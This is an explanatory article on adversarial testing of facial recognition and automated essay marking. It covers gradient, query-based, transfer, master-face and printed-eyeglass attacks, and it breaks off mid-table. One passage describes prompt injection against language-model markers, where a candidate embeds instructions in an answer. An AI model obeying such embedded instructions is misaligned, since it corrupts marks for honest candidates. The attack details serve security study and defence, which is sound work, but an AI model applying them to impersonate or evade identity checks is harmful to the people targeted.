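# Adversarial testing of facial recognition and automated marking systems

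## How the systems reach a decision, and what counts as an attack

Adversarial testing means building inputs to make an automated system give a wrong answer, so that the people responsible for the system can find and measure its weaknesses. Researchers have taken the practice furthest with facial recognition, the software that decides whether two pictures show the same person. It applies equally to automated markers, meaning any software that scores written or spoken answers. The Graduate Record Examination, used for admission to graduate schools, and the English-language test TOEFL both already rely on automated markers for essays.

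Face matchers and automated markers both reduce a complicated input to numbers, then use those numbers to make a decision, such as whether to open a gate or what score to give an essay. Both can be very accurate on the inputs people ordinarily give them. An adversarial input is one that somebody has built or altered on purpose so that the system gives a result its designers would call wrong. A system's error rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how often adversarial inputs succeed.

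### From a photograph to a yes or no

A face matcher works in stages, and *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives typical sizes for the data at each stage. A surveillance image has about two million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks on it, such as the centres of the eyes. The software then rotates, scales and crops the image so that the landmarks sit in standard positions, leaving a square of 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in total). A neural network converts that square into 512 numbers, called an embedding. The network is trained to give photographs of the same person embeddings that are close together and photographs of different people embeddings that are far apart.

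The alignment step can make these systems more accurate. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a rise in accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% when developers added alignment to FaceNet, a well-known network. This change removed about two thirds of the errors.

To compare two embeddings *x* and *y*, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

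$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out the overall size of each list. The result, *S*, is the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The system accepts the pair as the same person if *S* is high enough.

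The score required for a match is a choice. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance prototype, returns a match above 0.35, while *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) uses 0.5. Both compare embeddings from ArcFace, a widely used family of recognition networks. In *NIST Symposium*, a briefing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Watson point out that the score is neither a probability nor a "percentage match", and that the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy.

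### Two ways to be wrong

A matcher's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts as the same person. Its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their stored picture that it rejects.

Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Take twenty invented comparisons. Ten pair a person with his or her own photograph and score 0.82, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.38 and 0.31. Ten pair strangers and score 0.52, 0.44, 0.37, 0.29, 0.22, 0.18, 0.11, 0.06, 0.02 and −0.05. If a score at or above the threshold counts as a match, as it does in NIST (2019), the rates come out like this:

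| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 60% |

Real systems separate the two groups far better. Grother and colleagues show that one vendor's false non-match rate fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023, at a threshold that lets through one stranger in a million. Border rules are looser. The *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* from Frontex, the EU's border agency, call for a false accept rate of 0.1% or less at passport gates, with at most 5% of rightful travellers refused. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329*, which covers the register of non-EU visitors, requires a false non-match rate under 1% at a false match rate of 0.05%.

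These measurements, however, use strangers who are not trying to impersonate anyone. Under the European Commission's procedure, the software compares each traveller's sample with other people's samples picked at random from the database. Frontex recommends comparing each live face with the passport photographs of the previous ten travellers, and collecting at least 30,000 such comparisons. A false match rate of 0.1% means that roughly one random stranger in a thousand would pass. It does not measure how often someone would pass by choosing a passport with a similar-looking photograph or by wearing a mask. Live records cannot supply those figures either, because the statistics count an impostor who gets through as a correctly matched genuine traveller. In a note, the Commission calls the genuine comparisons "assumed" because nobody can be certain that they include no impostor.

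### Three kinds of automated marker

*Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, describes five ways to mark an answer. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as giving one mark if the answer contains the word "oxygen" and none if it doesn't. The other four fall into three kinds, which differ mainly in where human judgement enters the process.

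The oldest kind is regression on hand-built features. Developers choose properties of a text that a program can compute, perhaps the number of words or a measure of vocabulary, and there may be more than a thousand of them. A regression then finds a weight for each, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the marks that people gave a set of training essays. In its plainest form:

mark = w₀ + w₁ × length + w₂ × vocabulary + …

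An expert can read the weights and work out exactly why an essay got a 4. The developers also decide which features to leave out. Length is a difficult choice because including it may bring the software's marks closer to human ones, but most tests aren't meant to measure the number of words.

In the second kind, a neural network learns its own features from human-marked answers. Developers either train the network from scratch or take a language model already trained on general text, such as Google's BERT, and train it further on marked answers. Many of the learned features mean nothing to a human reader, and even experts cannot trace how they combine into a mark.

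The third kind is a general language model that receives a rubric (a written mark scheme) and the answer, sometimes with a few marked examples. Its main appeal is that one system can serve many exams, because it is not trained on human marks for each task. It may give the same answer different marks on different runs. Because the model receives both the rubric and the answer as text, a candidate can also try prompt injection, which means including words in the answer that the model will treat as an instruction. A regression on word counts is not open to this attack.

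### What agreement with human markers measures

Developers usually judge a marker by how closely its marks follow human ones, and the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found it to be the most common choice in the studies it collected. The definition in *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) comes to this:

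$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum (h - m)^2}{D}$$

Here *h* is the mark that a person gave a script, *m* is the mark from the software, and the top line adds up the squared gaps over all the scripts. *D* is the total expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. On a scale of 1 to 6, a 5 in place of a 6 adds 1 to the total, and a 1 in place of a 6 adds 25. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance gives 0. By the convention that *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate agreement and 0.8 or more is almost perfect. In practice kappa cannot reach 1, because human marks contain errors too. Uto (2026) derives the maximum for a given set of essays in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*

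*How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) shows that a system can do respectably on this measure using only an essay's length. The study's baseline gives the shortest essay in the batch the lowest mark and the longest the highest, and marks the rest in proportion to their length. On ASAP, a standard public collection of marked school essays, this rule reached a kappa of 0.523, which is moderate agreement. It beat every language model in the study, all of them small enough to run on a home graphics card. But a candidate who knew the rule could get top marks by filling pages with anything.

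So kappa describes only the scripts in the sample, which came from people who were mostly trying to write a good essay. Adding a few deceptive scripts would hardly help, because kappa is an average. Suppose that 1,000 scripts give a kappa of 0.80, with both sets of marks spread by about one point around the same mean. The squared differences between the two marks then add up to about 400, against 2,000 expected by chance. One worthless script that gets a 6 instead of a 1 adds 25 to that total and lowers kappa to about 0.79, a change nobody would notice.

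According to the guidance that Williamson reviews, agreement with human marks does not by itself establish that a system's marks are valid. If agreement is the only evidence, a developer can claim only that the software predicts human marks, which it could do by a method that has nothing to do with good writing. David Williamson and colleagues, in a 2012 framework that the Ofqual paper discusses, also thought candidates were very likely to change how they write once they knew that software would mark them. A kappa calculated from scripts that candidates wrote for human readers may then no longer hold.

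### Wrong on purpose

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Under this definition, the input needs no special properties beyond having come from an adversary. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker makes a small change to an example that the system had handled correctly. The broader definition fits better here because it includes masks and essays of impressive-sounding nonsense, neither of which is a small change to an earlier input.

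Whether a facial recognition system erred is a question of fact, because the two pictures either show the same person or do not. An attacker may want to be accepted as a particular other person (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised (evasion). Kilany and Mahfouz call the second "obfuscation", while NIST (2025) uses "evasion" for any attack that alters the input to a finished system.

A wrong mark is harder to identify, because there may be no fact to check it against. The natural standard is the mark that trained people would give if they followed the mark scheme. An adversarial answer is then one written to gain score inflation, a rise in the mark that no improvement in the answer justifies. But Williamson notes that where marking involves subjective judgement, a range of marks may be legitimate. A rise of one mark on a long essay could fall inside that range, so it would be weak evidence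 of a successful attack.

Facial recognition and automated marking systems make errors even when nobody is attacking them. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which reports its continuing tests of face matchers, false non-matches depend strongly on picture quality, and false matches come mainly from real resemblance between faces. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), 12 of 18 language models marked essays lower on average than people did. An attacker's input may be identical to one that causes an error by accident, but the attacker searches for the error and then repeats it. A weakness that normally affects one script in ten thousand is negligible, but it becomes significant if someone sells it to ten thousand candidates.

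Some cheating works without any error by the scorer. If a candidate hands in an essay that a cousin wrote, the marker may give the text the right mark, but the candidate has lied about who wrote it. Similarly, if a traveller obtained a genuine passport under a false name with his own photograph, the system at the border correctly matches his face to the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues argue more generally that adversarial examples may be the wrong frame for the problem if an attacker has an easier way to the goal that doesn't require the model to make an error. Invigilators and document checks deal with such cases, which a more robust scorer would not prevent.

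### Two attackers

Whether an attack is realistic depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, can change, and can try before the real attempt. Knowledge ranges from white-box, with access to the system's internal workings, to black-box, with access only to its outputs. An attacker with white-box access can use the network's gradients to compute a change to the input directly. NIST says such attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and that the main reason to study them is to test systems against the worst case.

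Here is a threat model for an impostor at a passport gate and for a candidate who wants more marks than the answer deserves.

| | Traveller at a passport gate | Candidate in an exam hall |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | To pass as the person in the passport | The highest mark available, whatever the quality of the answer |
| Knows | The passport photograph; probably nothing about the matcher | Past papers; perhaps that software does the marking |
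| Can change | His or her own face, and whatever else the camera records | Every word of the answer, from memory and within the time |
| Can try first | Other matchers at home; at the gate, a short attempt that staff may be watching | Other markers at home; in the hall, one script with no feedback |

The traveller's main constraint is that other people are watching. Frontex wants the result of each check shown on a monitoring screen, preferably with the live picture beside the one from the passport chip, and says the process should include a way to detect fakes. A disguise therefore has to look like a face to staff as well as to the software, but it doesn't have to look like the traveller's own face, which the staff have never seen. Gilmer and colleagues use this case to show that even a large, visible change can matter for security if it avoids suspicion.

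How a candidate can attack a marking system depends mainly on whether a person will read the script. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark, so in England an answer written to fool the software would also have to convince a person at some stage. If software alone marks the exam, the answer need not make sense to a human reader. Handwriting is another obstacle. Most scripts for the qualifications that Ofqual regulates are on paper, and Williamson warns that newer handwriting recognition may "correct" what a student wrote or prefer common words to exact ones. A trick that depends on an odd spelling might therefore be lost before the answer is marked.

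Neither attacker can practise on the real system, so both must build their attack on a different system and rely on transfer, which means that an attack built on one system also works on another. The candidate also faces new questions each session, so would do best with a universal attack, a single alteration that works on many different inputs.

The two systems also differ in timing. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker must move first. A passport gate has to decide within seconds, but an exam board collects every script before it has to issue any marks. The board could in principle search them all for suspicious patterns and adjust the marker, though it gains the advantage only if someone does the search.

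### Why accurate systems can be fooled

The usual explanation for both technologies is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Training rewards a network for right answers on the training data, so it also rewards the use of any cue that goes along with those answers, whether or not the cue has anything to do with the task.

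Marking is meant to measure a construct, the knowledge or skill that the test is about. A construct-irrelevant cue is a property of the answer that is not part of the construct. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) gives text length as the main example, for both simple markers and more recent neural ones. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the correlation between human marks and essay length was 0.73. Most of that is probably legitimate, since people with more to say write more. An automated marker trained on such marks will learn to use length as a predictor, and this works very well on honest scripts. An attacker can exploit it by writing a long answer without the ideas to match.

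Facial recognition has the same weakness. NIST notes that reflections or eyeglasses in a picture can in principle cause false matches, and that such effects are specific to particular algorithms. Those algorithms evidently respond to something other than the face, and a traveller could try to exploit this by wearing glasses.

None of this requires machine learning. A person wrote the rule that looks for "oxygen", and it would presumably also reward a candidate who listed every gas he could remember. Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial inputs as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Machine learning makes the problem worse because nobody writes the rule, so nobody knows in advance which cue to guard.

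Length may be the wrong cue to guard against in the newest markers. Across the 18 language models in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the median correlation between marks and length was only 0.42, well below the human figure. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found much the same on another set of essays, with 0.39 for models against 0.71 for humans. These models did not learn from those human marks, so they had less chance to pick up the habit of favouring length. They may have other biases, and the standard checks can miss them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial using simulated data, deliberately builds a preference for longer answers into its model ratings. Five steps of checking agreement and consistency failed to reveal it. It appeared only in a regression of the gap between model and human ratings on length, where about ten extra words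 were worth 0.23 of a scale point. Someone would have to suspect length already to run that regression.

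## Computing an attack on a face matcher

An attacker who can see inside a neural network does not have to guess which cues it relies on. The network's gradients give, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would move the output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this to find the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a picture a wrong label of their choosing. For a picture *x* with *m* pixel values between 0 and 1, a change *r* and a wrong label *l*, the problem is:

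$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here *f* is the classifier, and the double bars denote the overall size of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search that follows the gradients. The search found a barely visible change for every picture they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered picture in one set as an ostrich.

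Sensitivity to noise alone does not explain the networks' errors. On handwritten digits, they still classified about half correctly when random noise made the digits hardly readable. The computed changes were less than a tenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero.

### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that simple addition is enough to explain why small changes to an image can fool a deep network. Researchers had at first suspected the extreme complexity of these networks. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, an attacker can raise it by adding a small amount ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight. These small increases add up to ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of pixels.

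In an invented example, a picture has 10,000 pixels, the average weight is 0.01, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01. Each pixel adds 0.0001 to the score on average, and together they add 1.0. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which is too little to notice. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. A picture with more pixels is easier to attack, since the total grows while the change to each pixel stays the same.

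A deep network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one over short distances. One calculation of the gradient therefore gives a usable attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Training tries to reduce the loss *J*, which measures how wrong a network with weights θ is about an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows how the loss responds to each pixel. Taking its sign keeps the direction and discards the size, so every pixel moves by exactly ε. In Goodfellow and colleagues' simplest test, the error rate of a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The change in this test was visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

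The approximation gets worse as the picture moves away from where the attacker computed the gradient. A stronger attack, usually called projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to within ε of it. With ε at 0.03 and α at 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and rises by α four times would reach 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

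A face matcher compares embeddings instead of choosing a label, so the attacker replaces the cost with the similarity score *S*. If *f* now turns a photograph into its embedding, the two goals are:

$$\text{impersonation:}\quad \max_{|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon} S\big(f(x+\eta),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

$$\text{evasion:}\quad \min_{|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon} S\big(f(x+\eta),\, f(x_{\text{own}})\big)$$

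The attacker can stop once the score crosses the system's threshold. Impersonation is usually harder than evasion, because the altered photograph's embedding has to be close to one particular person's, not just far from the attacker's own. Kilany and Mahfouz also describe targeted attacks as more complicated than untargeted ones.

The limit ε keeps the change invisible, which is useful only if a person will look at the picture. An attacker who can wear something may prefer to change a small area as much as necessary and leave the rest alone. Neither method works on text in this form, because nobody can change a word by one hundredth, so attacks on essays have to search among whole words.

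### When the system returns a score

Computing the gradient requires a copy of the network, which the operator of a commercial matcher does not normally hand out. But many matching services return a similarity or confidence score, and an attacker can estimate a useful direction by changing the picture slightly and seeing whether the score rises. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so testing them one at a time would take tens of thousands of queries for a single step. Practical attacks use random patterns that change many pixels at once.

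*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) used such a search to design a grey pattern that covers the forehead and prevents recognition. Each round generates about 32 random blobs, tries adding each one to the pattern, and keeps the one that lowers the score most. The search takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

Rate limits do little to stop this. Kaznacheev and colleagues list the limits of several commercial services, including 20 queries a minute on the free version of Microsoft's Azure Face and 10 a second on the paid version. At those rates, 10,000 queries take a little over eight hours or about 17 minutes. A limit on the number of attempts against one person's account would be far more restrictive.

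Attacks also need far fewer queries than before. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) needed only 100 in *Breaking High Confidence*, and report that earlier score-based attacks on faces used 50,000, 20,000 or 4,000. They worked out where the target's embedding must lie and then generated a new face to match it, instead of gradually altering a photograph.

The idea resembles finding a position from its distances to known landmarks. The attacker submits 100 faces, and each score shows how close one of them lies to the enrolled person. The attacker also has a substitute network, and computes an embedding for each of the 100 faces there. If *A* is the table of those embeddings, *s* the list of scores and *y* the unknown embedding of the target, then

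$$A\,y \approx s$$

This works because well-trained matchers arrange faces in similar patterns, even when their developers used different data and designs. A separate network then turns the estimate of *y* into a picture.

A hundred equations cannot fully determine an embedding of several hundred numbers, so the choice of faces matters. Kim and colleagues pick faces along the directions in which people's embeddings vary most. They also correct for differences between the substitute and the target system, and use a better network to generate the picture. An earlier attack with the same number of queries had none of these improvements, and when Kim and colleagues tried it against an open-source matcher, only about 0.2% of its faces passed a threshold that lets through one stranger in a million.

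The new attack succeeded against Amazon's Rekognition service for 92.8% of targets on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs. The confidence threshold was 99, the minimum Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The attack's success rate on open-source matchers ranged from 33% to 89% at the one-in-a-million threshold. A strict threshold therefore gives much less protection against this attacker than one would expect from its false match rate.

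These attacks need the scores from comparisons with the target's enrolled picture, but a phone or passport gate normally shows only whether it has accepted the face. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that an insider, such as a developer of the service, might have access to those scores, but that international standards often treat such access as unrealistic. Some attacks need even more access. The attack in *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses about 40% fewer queries to create an impersonation patch than the best earlier method, but it requires the system to return the embedding itself.

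An operator who returns scores can at least look for suspicious sequences of queries. Kim and colleagues note that gradual searches often leave recognisable patterns, because each query depends on the answer to the last. Their own attack uses 100 faces fixed in advance, so its queries don't show that pattern.

### When the system only accepts or rejects

Without a score, small changes to a picture usually produce no visible response, because a picture that is far from matching gets the same rejection as one that just misses. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, avoided this problem by starting from a picture that the system already accepts. For impersonation, that is a photograph of the target. The search then changes this picture step by step towards the attacker's own photograph, keeping a change only if it brings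 the picture closer and the system still accepts it. Evasion works the same way but can start from random noise, which the system doesn't recognise as anyone.

Purely random steps would be very inefficient, because in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the direction that would help. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of tries needed for one successful step can grow with the square of the number of dimensions. Their method biases each step towards the attacker's photograph, searches on a coarser grid of 45 by 45 pixels, and favours the parts of the picture where earlier steps succeeded.

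Every picture the attack keeps fools the matcher, so extra queries only make the change smaller. In impersonation tests on 500 pairs of strangers from LFW, the typical change to each colour value against the ArcFace matcher was about 12 brightness steps out of 255 after 1,000 queries. It fell to about 3 after 5,000 queries and to under 2 after 10,000. In the paper's illustrated examples, 2,000 queries were enough to make the changes hard to see.

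The researchers also tested a commercial service from the Chinese company Tencent, using ten pairs of faces and at most 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned scores, but the researchers used only whether each score was above 90. The remaining change averaged about 13 brightness steps, roughly the same as the method had left against ArcFace after a tenth as many queries. Ten pairs are too few for a reliable success rate, and the test is now seven years old, so it is mainly of historical interest.

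The method is also limited because it starts from the target's photograph. An attacker who can submit that photograph and faces no other check gets in with the first query. The thousands of queries that follow are worthwhile only if a person will see the picture and expects to see the attacker. A system that locks the account after a handful of attempts would end the search almost at once.

### Building the attack on a different matcher

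In a transfer attack, the attacker does all the computing on a substitute matcher and sends nothing to the real system until the final attempt. Hidden scores and limits on attempts therefore do not affect the preparation, but the attacker cannot tell beforehand whether the attack will work.

Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in their first experiments, but it was partial and depended on which network the attacker started from. Digits altered to fool one small network caused 20% errors in a smaller one, whereas larger random noise caused none. Digits altered to fool the smaller network caused 7% errors in the larger one.

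Attackers now commonly use several substitutes at once, reasoning that a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. *Adv-TGD* (2026) uses the gradients of three matchers and tests the result on a fourth that the attack has not used. At baseline, unaltered photographs already counted as successful impersonations 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% of the time for one matcher on one set of photographs. An attack with a 15% success rate in that case would have improved on unaltered photographs by only 1.4 percentage points.

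The forehead pattern of Kaznacheev and colleagues shows even more clearly why a baseline matters. They built it using scores from ArcFace, then tested it on FaceNet, an older matcher they had not used in the search. The pattern is a universal attack, meaning the same one is supposed to work for any wearer. The table shows how often different coverings prevented a match on LFW when added digitally to photographs.

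| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Piece of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Computed pattern, grey | 80.7% | 86.4% |
| Computed pattern, colour allowed | 70.1% | 58.2% |

The 86.4% success rate on FaceNet is only partly evidence of transfer, because a piece of someone else's forehead, which involves no computing, already defeated FaceNet 68.2% of the time. The search added 18 percentage points on FaceNet, against 75 on ArcFace. Allowing colour made the pattern less effective on both matchers, and on FaceNet the colour pattern did worse than the piece of forehead. One possible reason is that a search with more freedom finds patterns that suit ArcFace in particular. Kaznacheev and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the pattern works against commercial systems.

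Direct evidence on current commercial matchers is more limited. *Flux-Guard* (2026) protects people from unwanted recognition by altering their faces so that the software finds a resemblance to someone else. In tests on Face++ and Aliyun, it reports consistently high average confidence that the altered picture showed the other person. But we can't tell from an average how many pictures would pass a given threshold, and an identity check would normally use a strict one. The 92.8% against Rekognition is a much firmer result, though the attack needed 100 scores from the target system, so it doesn't measure transfer alone.

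### Master faces

A universal impersonation attack would be a single face that a matcher accepts for many different people's accounts. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) calls this a master face, by analogy with a master key. The attacker would not need a photograph of the victim or need to know who the victim was.

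The researchers searched with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. An evolutionary algorithm generated lists, counted how many people in LFW each resulting face matched, and based its next lists on the best ones. A second network learned to predict which lists were promising, so the search could skip many of the poor ones. To build a set of faces, the researchers removed everyone the latest face had matched and searched again among the people left.

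Nine faces matched 64% of the 5,749 people in LFW on a matcher called Dlib, and about 44% on FaceNet and on SphereFace. The threshold for FaceNet and SphereFace let through about one stranger in a thousand, so nine ordinary strangers would match only about 0.9% of people. These figures come from the same people the search used. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose a single face using 4,038 people and tested it on the other 1,711. It matched 17% to 22% of them, almost as large a share as in the first group.

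The master faces generalised to new people, at least within LFW. LFW is not representative, since only 22% of the people in it are women. Many of the master faces looked like older men. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that the older white men in LFW vary less than the younger ones, so one face can match more of them.

The master faces did not generalise to other matchers. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested the published images on six newer matchers with three collections of photographs. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, a master face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as an ordinary stranger's photograph would. Results were no better on LFW, which the original search had used, and this suggests that the attack failed because the matchers were different rather than because the people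 were.

Terhörst and colleagues added a theoretical argument that master faces should become less effective as matchers improve. If a matcher separated everyone perfectly, the number of people it could tell apart would grow exponentially with the length of its embeddings, while the number a single face could match would grow much more slowly. But they could compute this only for embeddings of 3 to 10 numbers and had to extrapolate to 512. The experiments are much stronger evidence, because the argument also assumes perfect separation, and master faces rely on matchers separating people imperfectly.

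As their critics acknowledge, Shmelkin and colleagues never claimed that their faces would work on other matchers. The more important disagreement was over whether newer matchers are vulnerable when the attacker runs the search directly on them. Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022), in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, ran that search on three matchers from 2021. Nine faces matched 6% to 9% of LFW, far below the earlier figures but well above the 0.9% expected by chance.

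Part of that advantage could come from testing on the people used in the search. Friedlander and colleagues also used a more racially diverse collection and held some people out for testing. Nine faces matched 14.7% of these new people on one of the three matchers and 6% to 7% on the other two. The thresholds were looser in this test, so the faces of nine strangers would match roughly 3% of people by chance. The gain over chance was about fourfold on one matcher and closer to twofold on the others. Master faces still worked against newer matchers, but much less well.

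An attacker therefore needs access to the matcher that the target uses, and Paik and colleagues showed that this access may be for sale. Many organisations pay for a service such as Rekognition instead of building their own matcher, and their use of it is often public knowledge. An attacker can open an account with the same supplier and compare as many of his own pictures as he can pay for, without touching the target's system. He could test essays in the same way if an exam board marked them with a commercial language model.

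Their method arranges the scores for every pair of pictures in a table *S*. If the columns of *A* are the service's hidden embeddings, then

$$S = A^{T}A = L^{T}L, \qquad L = RA$$

The attacker can compute an *L* that satisfies this, and it equals *A* apart from an unknown rotation *R*. *L* is like a map drawn from the distances between towns, which is accurate except that nobody knows which way is north. Rotation doesn't affect which points lie close to the most people, so the attacker can choose the best points and then construct a face for each. The researchers choose the points one at a time, a standard shortcut that guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage available from the candidates.

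With 5 to 30 attempts, these faces got in between 1.75 and 9.5 times as often as ordinary strangers would. The tests covered open-source matchers and Rekognition, and the queries needed to build an attack cost at most $100. The absolute risk to any one account is still small. At a false match rate of one in ten thousand, the chance that any of 30 strangers would get in is about 0.3%. The largest improvement Paik and colleagues found at that setting, 8.17 times, would raise it to about 2.5%. But someone who could make 30 attempts on each of 1,000 accounts might get into about 25 of them.

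## Making an attack work in front of a camera

An attacker in front of a camera has less control over the image than one who can edit every pixel of the file. They can change only their own appearance, and the pixels also depend on the lighting, the lens, the angle of the head and how the software crops the picture.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured part of the difference between digital and physical attacks in *Accessorize to a Crime*. When their attack could change any pixel of a face in a digital picture, it fooled a network every time with an average change of only 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, about 13 times the size of that change.

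A scanner also holds the paper flat under constant light. On a face, a shadow can darken half the pattern, and a turn of the head makes it look narrower to the camera. From a few metres away, the pattern's finest details may be smaller than a pixel. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an early dispute over whether attacks could survive such conditions. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some could, and Lu and colleagues soon argued that such attacks were not easy to achieve.

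### Designing for bad conditions

The usual answer to movement and lighting is to compute one pattern that works across many simulated conditions. Let *t* be one set of conditions, such as a small rotation with dimmer light. If *x* is a picture of the wearer, *r* the pattern and *l* the label the attacker wants, the problem becomes:

$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[J\big(f(t(x+r)),\, l\big)\Big]$$

Here *J* measures how far the network's answer is from *l*, and 𝔼 takes the average over the conditions. A pattern that works only from straight ahead does badly on this average, so the search rejects it. This method is known as Expectation Over Transformation, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard one for physical attacks.

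Sharif and colleagues used a simple version of it for patterned eyeglass frames. They took a set *X* of photographs of the wearer, and at each step of the search they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. They also added two penalties:

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} J\big(f(x+r),\, l\big) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each penalty. *TV*, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

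$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A glasses frame in one solid color has a total variation of 0, while one with a fine black-and-white checkerboard pattern has a very high total variation. Cameras don't reliably capture sharp jumps between adjacent pixels, so an attack that depends on them will probably fail. Frames with smooth patterns also look more like real glasses.

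*NPS* is the non-printability score. For one pixel of colour *p̂*, with *P* as the set of colours the printer can produce, it is:

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

The formula multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour and each printable colour, so the score is zero if the pixel matches any of them. To find *P*, the researchers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. Printers also reproduce some printable colours incorrectly, so the researchers recorded the printed result for each colour they requested. They then requested the colour whose printed result was closest to the one they needed.

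### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because people commonly wear them, which gives the wearer an innocent explanation. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. Computing a pattern for the frames could take more than four hours on a laptop, and printing it cost about 22 cents.

The researchers had full access to the networks they attacked. They used one network, which recognised 2,622 celebrities, only for digital tests. They trained two more to recognise groups that included people who could wear the glasses. The smaller network covered ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities, and the larger one covered 143, including three of the researchers. Both identified about 97% of new pictures correctly.

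Those three authors wore the glasses and stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 pictures, and the table gives the share in which the attack worked. The last column counts only impersonations in which the network's confidence passed a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger. With unaltered pictures, 92% of correct identifications and almost no false ones passed those thresholds.

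| Network | Wearer | Evasion | Target of impersonation | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
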